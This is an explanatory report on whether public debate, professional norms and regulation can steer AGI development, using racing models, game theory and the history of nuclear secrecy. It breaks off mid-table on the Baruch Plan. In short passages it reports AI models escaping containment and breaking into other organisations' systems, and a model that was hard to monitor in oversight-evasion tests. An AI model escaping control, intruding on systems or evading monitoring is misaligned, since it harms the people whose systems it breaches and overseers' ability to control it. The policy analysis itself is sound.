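# How public debate, professional norms and government oversight shape the development of artificial general intelligence

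## What steering a technology means, and who decides how AGI is built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. Several large companies are trying to build it, and the president of one believes his company already has. Everyone else has a stake in how fast these companies go, what they produce, who may use the result and who owns it. People disagree about whether everyone else has any influence over these matters, as they did about nuclear power and genetic engineering.

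### AGI and related terms

The term AGI has no settled definition. METR, a research group that tests AI models, quotes an early definition from 1997, written in the context of international security, which describes AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain and could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. A much-quoted later definition, from the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an economic standard, based on whether a system can do people's jobs largely unsupervised.

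Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, preferred a psychological test. They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests, weighted them equally, and adapted psychologists' tests of those abilities for machines. GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI models from 2023 and 2025 that are now old, scored 27% and 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning new things. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score doesn't measure economic value or predict automation.

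The same machine can count as AGI under one definition and not the other. A system that retained nothing from one day to the next might still, with good notes, do most paid office work, so it would pass OpenAI's test and fail the psychological one. The reverse may also be possible, because OpenAI requires autonomy, while the psychological definition leaves open whether a system that only answers when prompted qualifies. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, points out this ambiguity. The difference between definitions had practical consequences on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI, and that he left users to decide whether Astra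 met the definition.

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans on nearly all intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar. It requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Its bar for AGI is lower than either definition above, since the system need only match the median person on most cognitive tasks. A frontier company trains the most capable models of the day. The usual examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

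Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, so each advance may speed up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good raised the possibility in 1965. It stayed theoretical for half a century, as *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recounts, and now some companies, including one called Recursive, exist to pursue it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through people, AI systems, automated tests and computers together, as well as through a program rewriting its own code. It also cautions that AI helping with research is not yet evidence of a sustained loop, in which each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next. In theory, such a loop could make the growth rate rise as capability rises. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems some friction usually levels off growth long before it becomes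 uncontrolled, and that nobody knows where this friction begins for AI.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says the company's own work has not reached that point. For people who hope to influence AGI from outside, the main problem with such self-improvement is that it speeds up research and leaves them less time to act, since elections, court cases and legislation take months or years.

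### Pace, direction, conditions of use and control

Steering a technology means changing something about it from what it would otherwise have been. A society might change four things.

Pace is how fast capabilities advance. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped containment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Pacing means deliberately limiting the pace of development without stopping it. A moratorium is a temporary halt, agreed or ordered, to a defined kind of work.

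Direction is what kind of AI people build. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) asks broadly what kind of AI the world really wants. The question arose more narrowly when OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than the company would like in tests of whether the model could evade oversight, and called the decline in monitorability serious. A developer or regulator could insist on models whose reasoning people can follow, which would change the direction of research regardless of its effect on speed.

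Conditions of use are rules about who may do what with a finished system. For example, OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers because it judged that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance.

Control concerns who owns the technology and who makes decisions about it. For years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so someone had to be able to determine when that happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from 2019 onwards. In December 2024, journalists reported that the two companies had tied the threshold to profits of about $100 billion. In October 2025,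 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026, they agreed on payments that no longer depended on technical progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause. The companies set all these terms in private contracts, although who owns AGI is a public question.

Any of the four can change without the others. Restricting Astra's cybersecurity abilities changed who could use them but did not by itself slow the training of the next model. The claim that nobody can stop AGI is about pace, and it could be true while much about AGI's use and ownership was still undecided.

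### Where the decisions fall

People could change course at several stages in the development of an AI model. The first is funding, where investors and company boards decide how much to spend, whereas governments paid for the atomic bomb. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about two and a half times a year over the past decade.

The companies spend the money on chips and data centres, for which they depend on chipmakers, electricity suppliers, the authorities that grant building permits, and governments that can restrict chip exports. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised processors at its site in Texas. A project of that size needs land and a connection to the grid, so outsiders can learn about it in advance and sometimes object.

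A much smaller group chooses the research goal. OpenAI's leaders aim to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A signatory of an October 2025 public statement calling for superintelligence research to stop described superintelligence in Asia Times as "a strategic goal determined by a privileged few". Researchers have some influence over this choice because they can argue, refuse or leave.

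An AI system gains its capability during training, which the company's own managers and researchers run. They choose the data, the safeguards and when to stop. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". Most of what the public knows about the summer's training pause also comes from OpenAI.

Then the company uses the model internally, where customers and the press can't directly see what it does. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of work by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, for every working day of human labour. At Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software as of May. Five days after Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium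 Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Rules that apply only at release therefore take effect after the company has already used the model, possibly to build the next one.

The company also largely controls release, the decision that outsiders watch most closely. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests because its own framework called for them. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American government's pre-release review was voluntary and expressly not a preclearance system, and that Europe had no check before release.

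### Three channels of influence

People who do not run a frontier company can influence these decisions in three main ways. Public debate, which includes journalism, campaigns, protest and elections, works by persuading voters, employees and customers. Professional norms are practitioners' shared expectations, without legal force, about what work they should do, publish or refuse. In this spirit, OpenAI pledges in its charter to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with good values that comes close to building AGI first. The details would be agreed case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Institutional oversight is review or control by bodies with formal authority, such as funders, regulators, courts and legislatures, and is the only one of the three that can bind an unwilling company.

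Each channel influences the others, but not reliably, as the events of 2026 show. AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems, and the disclosures became what political scientists call a focusing event, one that suddenly draws public and political attention to a risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies had already asked the US government to support work on the means to pace automated AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collected five national polls, with varying wording,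 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

The Trump administration refused. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited competition with China: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Public and professional opinion had agreed, but federal policy did not follow.

AI companies also exert influence of their own. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology firms of paying lobbyists to oppose what they support in public, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require. Such suspicion leads some people to want neither companies nor governments to decide how AGI is built. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens'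 assembly independent of the companies and of national governments.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the polygraph, argues from history that experts' policing of themselves has never been enough and that scientists have never had sole say over how a technology was used. The essay opens with a more ambitious claim, that people can govern technologies because they make them. This does not follow as it stands, because people also create traffic jams and bank runs, which they often cannot control. Whether people can deliberately control something they produce together depends on who can act, what they would lose by acting and how the others would respond.

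### The problem of the counterfactual

Steering a technology means changing what would otherwise have happened to it, so proving it requires some idea of that alternative, which researchers call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. If a technology stalls after protests, the protests may have been the cause, but the technology may also have cost too much, found too few buyers or failed to work.

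A slowdown in AI progress could also have causes other than regulation. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely but describes several ways it could happen: returns to scale might diminish, more data and computing power might not produce good research judgement, chip factories and power grids might not expand fast enough, or a shock might cut the supply of chips or electricity. If progress flattened in the year after a strict new law, the law's supporters would claim the credit, even though the cause might be a shortage of electrical transformers.

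A measure can slow AI development considerably and still leave it moving fast. Genewein and colleagues break the yearly growth of "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms, into three factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. Their product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten. If a measure froze investment at its present level, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 every year. An observer who saw such rapid progress might well conclude that the measure had failed, even though it had cut the yearly multiple by more than half.

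A restriction can also sharply reduce the work it targets while changing little overall. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence of Astra's cybersecurity abilities, OpenAI confined work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. Because those models had been using roughly three times as much to begin with, this increase offset about 85% of the drop, and total use hardly changed. OpenAI says the figures are consistent with researchers switching to work that was still allowed. The figures cover only one week at one company, and an hour of computing on a weaker model may not advance the field as much as an hour on the strongest. But the same problem arises on a larger scale whenever a halt in one firm or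 country might send the work to another.

No single method gets round all this, but several kinds of evidence bear on it:

- Theory can identify the mechanisms by which a society might redirect a technology and the conditions they need, though not whether those conditions hold.
- The histories of nuclear technology and genetic engineering show who decided what, and for which stated reasons, in cases where the outcome is known.
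- Comparisons across many technologies can show how often restraint occurs, and natural experiments, which use an outside shock or rule change to compare otherwise similar groups, can sometimes measure what a particular restriction did.
- Surveys and survey experiments show what people want from AI and whether new information changes their answers, but not how much the issue weighs when they vote.
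- Direct observation of AI up to December 2026 shows whether researchers, campaigners and governments have altered actual decisions about the technology in question, usually with no comparison case and little time for the effects to appear.

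## Theories of whether a society can redirect a technology

Technological determinism is a family of views that hold that technology develops largely by its own logic and societies have to adapt. Most historians and sociologists of technology reject it. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* says they find such ideas "laughable" because close study of any technology reveals choices and conflicts rather than the laws a determinist would expect. By contrast, Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* observes that Senator Bernie Sanders and nearly every other influential American who speaks about AI describe it as in some basic way out of control. Scholars may still have dismissed determinism too quickly, since its modern defenders argue from competition between people and don't assume that machines have a will.

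### The case that steering fails

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, published the modern argument in 2015 and restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He wanted to explain long, regular trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Such regularity would be odd if history were just the sum of what people try to do. For example, the density of transistors on a chip rose so steadily that engineers could predict it years ahead, and German and Japanese output soon returned to its earlier path after the Second World War.

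Dafoe's explanation is selection among competing groups. Any group can decide what to build, but to maintain its way of life it must compete with other groups for resources, and it may eventually have to defend them by force. Once one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others must adopt it too or fall behind. This can happen even if nobody wants it. It does not require constant war, because governments and firms foresee defeat and act early, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash.

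Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians doubt that Japan gave up firearms so thoroughly, but it fell far behind the West. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon and said he would return with a larger force. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe's reading is that Japan chose its own course only as long as the West allowed it to.

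Two centuries is a long time, however, and the sea gave Japan more freedom than a country with open land borders would have had. Selection explains much less about when competitive pressure will reach groups than about which groups last. It also favours only technologies that benefit their adopters. If an AGI would escape its builders' control and ruin them, competition would give nobody a reason to build it, although a rival who misjudged the danger might do so anyway.

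The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that possible technologies could give them. He argued that a neglected line of research gets easier as instruments and general knowledge improve, until even a tiny effort succeeds. The conjecture could be false, he wrote, if some possible technology were too hard to develop with any amount of effort, or if people could develop it but never did, even while other research continued.

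Bostrom's conjecture sets no date, so it is compatible with a delay of fifty years or five hundred. He also allows that people may obtain a capability and never use it. Even if he is right, then, a society could still steer AGI, though it could not put off the capability forever. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) bases a policy on this, called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The order in which they arrive matters even if both are inevitable. Bostrom would therefore discourage research on separating uranium isotopes by laser, which could make bomb material easier to produce, and encourage better ways of detecting secret weapons programmes.

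Dafoe thinks the idea of redirecting a technology is important but doubts that people can often do it. A funder would have to identify two viable paths, when even one is hard enough to find that investors would pay a lot to know it. The funder would then have to foresee the consequences of each path.

### Social shaping and technologies left unbuilt

Scholars of the social shaping of technology study how engineers, firms, users and governments determine the form a technology takes. Early bicycles, for example, came in several rival designs for different riders, and mechanics alone did not determine the modern design. Dafoe accepts much of this work. He observes that researchers who study particular decisions closely tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find trends. He compares those who study long trends to someone who notices that the sea is highest when the Moon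 is overhead. An expert on wind and waves would be wrong to dismiss that pattern just because nobody could yet explain it.

Each side may be right at its own scale. AGI is hard to assign to either, because a small number of identifiable people are making the decisions over a few years while facing the kind of competition Dafoe describes.

Other critics of inevitability appeal to the historical record. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists strategically promising technologies that states delayed or dropped, from weather weapons to most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments began or considered. He thinks people underestimate the number of such cases because rejected proposals are less well remembered than the weapons states built, and later readers assume the proposals would never have worked. In a few of his cases, decision-makers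 held back because of concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould acted against bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace also points out that countries have barely pursued human cloning, though they never explicitly agreed not to.

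These examples refute the claim that people build every valuable technology as soon as they can. They don't show how often restraint succeeds, because both writers looked for cases of it, and Maas concedes that governments sometimes quit because a project looked unworkable or too expensive. He expects AI to be harder to restrain. Past projects were easier to abandon when they took a long time, promised an uncertain reward and produced nothing to sell along the way, whereas AI companies sell each model while developing the next. It also helped if a single institution owned the work or if the public disliked it.

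### The Collingridge dilemma

To restrain a technology, people must also know what harms to avoid and still be able to change the technology. David Collingridge argued in *The social control of technology* (1980) that these two requirements conflict. Early on, people can change a technology easily but can't predict its social effects. Later they can see the effects, but by then so much depends on the technology that change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

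AI already has some features of Collingridge's later stage, when a technology has become entrenched. In July 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on the AI story, and that a record third of American wealth depended on the same stocks. A slowdown could therefore hurt people who have never thought about AI. Yet the effects of AGI are still as hard to foresee as those of any new technology. A government that wants to act may have to change an entrenched technology without knowing its effects, which is worse than the choice Collingridge described.

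*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support as parts of the ability to control a technology. An accident may produce political support quickly, but training inspectors takes much longer.

Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep their decisions correctable, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He wanted them to prefer options that were easy to reverse, look for errors early and avoid dependence on any one system. Genus and Stirling (2018) found in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation cite his dilemma much more than they engage with his work.

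Responsible innovation is an attempt to build public values into research before a technology becomes entrenched. In an influential version from 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten asked researchers and funders to anticipate consequences, question their own assumptions, include the public and change course as they learn. Anticipatory governance, associated with the political scientist David Guston, combines foresight with public engagement and brings social scientists into laboratories to work alongside engineers. Participants consider several possible futures so that they will recognise problems sooner, whichever one occurs. An AI company following this advice might release a system in stages, under conditions it had set beforehand, and its customers might keep enough staff to work without the system.

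All this helps developers notice a problem, but they must also be free to act on it. A laboratory funded by public grants can wait for a review, but a company may feel it can't if it expects a rival to overtake it in the meantime.

### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can push AI developers to take fewer precautions. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

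A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A higher maximum capability, *μ*, means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking, because a team gains little from cutting corners when differences in capability are large. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

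In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, where *μ* is the importance of skill. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But with *n* teams, the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and then lowering safety adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*. The risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*) when *μ* is less than *en*, and zero otherwise. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

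Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for better-informed teams. With enmity at 1 and *μ* at 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capabilities adds to the danger because it lets teams see when taking risks is worthwhile. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so disaster becomes likely only when all the teams are weak. If capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, making capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own, but it is safest if no team knows even its own.

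Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, a larger field is more likely to have a strong winner that didn't need to cut corners. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. With *μ* at 1, it raises the risk from 56% to 72%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Merging would also leave fewer people in control of AGI, a drawback the model doesn't include.

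The finding about information concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it is not a general argument against making frontier companies publish more. The teams in the model never inspect one another's precautions or make agreements, whereas companies can hardly keep an agreement on the pace of development if nobody can check compliance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. A regulator could perhaps collect information on both capability and safety, and publish mainly the safety information.

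Grace questions whether AI development is a race. She begins with an ordinary arms race in which each player loses 1 unit by building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the other player does. She then adds a chance that building by anyone destroys everything, in which case both players lose 10. If that chance is 50%, each player does best to copy the other. Below 45%, building is better whatever the other player does, and above 90%, not building is. Grace made up the numbers, so a real company can't use these thresholds to decide what to do. But her example shows how two people can agree about the logic of competition and still disagree about racing, because one of them thinks AGI is more dangerous.

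### A two-company game

The employees who signed the July 2026 petition for pacing said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate although both would be better off cooperating. A small example makes it possible to calculate what would change the companies' incentives. Companies A and B each choose whether to pace or race. The payoffs are invented, with A's first:

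| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | −3, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −3 by pacing. Racing therefore dominates, meaning it is better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both companies race and each gets −1, when each could have had 4 if both had paced.

Now suppose that a company that races expects a penalty *P*. Racing against a rival that paces yields 5 − *P*, which is less than 4 once *P* exceeds 1. Mutual pacing is then stable, because neither company gains by breaking away. Mutual racing is also stable as long as −1 − *P* is better than −3, the payoff from pacing alone. When *P* is between 1 and 2, each company will therefore do what it expects the other to do. Once *P* exceeds 2, pacing is best whatever the rival does.

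If the penalty is 3 and the probability of detection is *q*, the expected penalty is 3*q*. So *q* must exceed 1/3 for mutual pacing to be stable, and 2/3 for pacing to be the best choice in every case. Doubling the penalty to 6 would halve both thresholds.

Most of the penalty comes from institutional oversight, which can fine a company or keep its product off the market. Public debate can add to the penalty by driving customers away, and it can lead legislators to create one. Detection depends more on professional norms. Employees are likely to be the first to know about a secret training run, and they will be more willing to report it if their colleagues consider reporting a duty. Government inspectors and embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's) could further raise the chance of detection.

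The penalty must apply to both companies. If a penalty above 2 applies only to A, then A will pace and B will race, leaving A with −3 and B with 5. American companies fear this outcome if their own government restrains them and China's does not restrain its companies. Inspectors also make mistakes, and if there is a probability *f* that they wrongly penalise a company that is pacing, then *q* − *f*, rather than *q*, must exceed 1/3 or 2/3.

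Real companies also make such choices repeatedly. Each could threaten to race forever once the other had raced. This threat could sustain pacing without any penalty if each company could see what the other had done and valued the next round at least one-sixth as much as the present one. Most businesses value the future more than that. But the threat fails if one round of racing can give the winner an unbeatable lead, as some people expect to happen through recursive self-improvement.

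The general public isn't a player in this game, although it would suffer much of the harm from an accident and would lose some of the benefits of faster progress if companies paced themselves. A patient waiting for a cure that AGI might find could reasonably count mutual pacing as a loss. The model can help people work out how to make companies pace, but not whether they should.

### Expectations and race narratives

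In the game, when the expected penalty is between 1 and 2, the outcome depends on what each player believes about its rival. Expectations also affect research when a promising forecast attracts investors and graduates, whose money and work make it more likely to come true. A standard example is Moore's law, the steady rise in transistor density, which Dafoe also cites as a trend beyond anyone's individual choice. Chipmakers treated it as a timetable and invested to keep up because each expected its competitors to do the same.

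Mistaken beliefs can also hold back a technology. Maas reports that people in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them. He also suggests that early funding for symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules, may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's models, by decades. Dafoe suspects that people often exaggerate such effects. He argues that neural networks also needed cheap computing, and that once it was available, any doctoral student might have made the breakthrough.

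The idea of a race with China is now one of the most important expectations about AGI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence and that American talk of one could help bring it about. The game suggests that if the expected penalty is in the middle range, a government or company that becomes convinced its rival will race does better to race too. The rival can then cite this as proof of hostile intent.

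Grace thinks people find the image of a race so natural that they apply it even where the incentives don't fit. She also argues that if only China is keeping the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. The two countries are competing, and Axios reports that Chinese models with freely downloadable weights are closing the gap with American ones. But a country can try to catch up in AI, or to sell it cheaply, without trying to build superintelligence first.

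People also disagree about whether AGI should be the goal of research. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025) that the term creates an illusion of consensus, makes choices about values look like neutral technical matters, and excludes people who might have chosen other aims. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead. Dafoe discusses a related complaint, that describing AGI as inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine something different. He answers that reformers need a realistic picture of what they can change, or they will spend their effort on changes that competition will undo.

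Dafoe works for a company that is trying to build AGI, so he has an interest in this dispute, but his answer depends on the factual question of whether general systems outcompete specialised ones. If they do, persuading researchers to change their goals may achieve little unless their competitors also change theirs. If specialised systems would serve most customers and armies about as well, the pursuit of AGI owes more to the people who chose it as a goal, and to the investors who believed them, than to competition.

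## Historical case: nuclear weapons and nuclear power

A case history can use letters, minutes and memoirs to show whether an argument changed a particular decision or came too late, but it can't show how often either happens. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) warn that the attempt to control the atomic bomb in the 1940s is close to a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore pay more attention to how participants interpreted information and made plans than to how the episode ended.

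The history of nuclear technology involves professional norms, government oversight and public debate. Physicists tried to censor themselves, governments discussed sharing control of the bomb, and citizens campaigned against weapons tests, missiles and power stations.

### The physicists' secret

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, began thinking in 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more reactions. In 1935 he suggested to colleagues in Britain that physicists should share dangerous results only with laboratories in a few trusted countries. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also found secrecy alien to science.

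The question of secrecy became urgent in January 1939, when news reached New York that uranium nuclei could split. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Szilárd asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

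On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a competing group in Paris, and said a cable might follow if the Americans agreed to withhold results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French published their evidence that fission releases neutrons, the particles that could sustain a chain reaction.

The Columbia group had found the same thing and had asked the journal Physical Review to delay its papers. Fermi now thought there was no secret left. Szilárd answered that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission released. He and his friends won promises of cooperation from prominent British physicists, a laboratory in Washington and the editor of Physical Review. Under their plan, journals would not print papers but would record the date they received them, so that authors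 would keep the credit for their discoveries.

Joliot refused in early April. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account, attributed his refusal to a single letter that Physical Review had published before all the Americans had joined the pact. Weart found several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If a rival published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news report had also persuaded the French that the main facts were already public. Joliot's choice depended on what he expected the others to do, as a company's choice does in the two-company game when the penalty for racing is moderate.

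On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, which began to support research.

Physicists in the United States eventually censored themselves. In February 1940 Szilárd withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. When he asked the government's uranium committee to act on secrecy, an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. That spring George Pegram, an administrator at Columbia, persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbed few neutrons. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper that suggested a way to make plutonium, which later fuelled the Nagasaki bomb. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of Turner's process because they hadn't seen its connection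 with fission.

The resulting protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council. He wrote to journal editors, proposing that they send him papers they were unsure about publishing for a group of physicists to review. He expected to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates. The editors agreed, and Smyth reported that the voluntary system was very successful. The main change since 1939 was the course of the war. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but German troops were now defeating France.

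Historians disagree about how much this secrecy achieved. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is far easier to obtain than the alternative, heavy water. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured high neutron absorption in German graphite, and the German programme came to rely on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought publishing Fermi's figure for neutron absorption in carbon could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

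Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. The best German graphite had an absorption of 7.7 millibarns (a unit for how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron), compared with 4.1 for the graphite in the first American reactor. A German theorist had put the highest workable value at 7.8, so the German material was barely usable even in theory. It contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly and which heating couldn't remove. The Americans had found unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, whereas Germany was short of coke even for steel. A German physicist detected the boron in 1941. The army knew about it when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

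Park and colleagues don't discuss the censorship, but if they are right, Fermi's figure would have shown the Germans that pure carbon could work without helping them obtain any. With the figure, they might still have looked harder for it in 1940. Their shortage of coke doesn't affect the value of withholding Turner's paper. The censorship also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission research had vanished from Western journals and urged Stalin to start work on a bomb.

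### International control and the Baruch Plan

After the war, many scientists from the American bomb project believed there was "no secret to be kept", as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts. They expected Soviet physicists to discover whatever American physicists had, so secrecy would gain only a little time and have serious drawbacks. They campaigned for international control instead.

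In March 1946 a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, drafted what became the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They thought that inspecting national nuclear plants would never be enough, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own every uranium mine and every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no country would have a decisive lead if the arrangement collapsed. President Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, altered the proposal before presenting it in June. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later with a separate proposal.

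| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | UN authority owns mines and dangerous plants | UN authority controls dangerous plants; private firms can mine and refine | States keep their plants |
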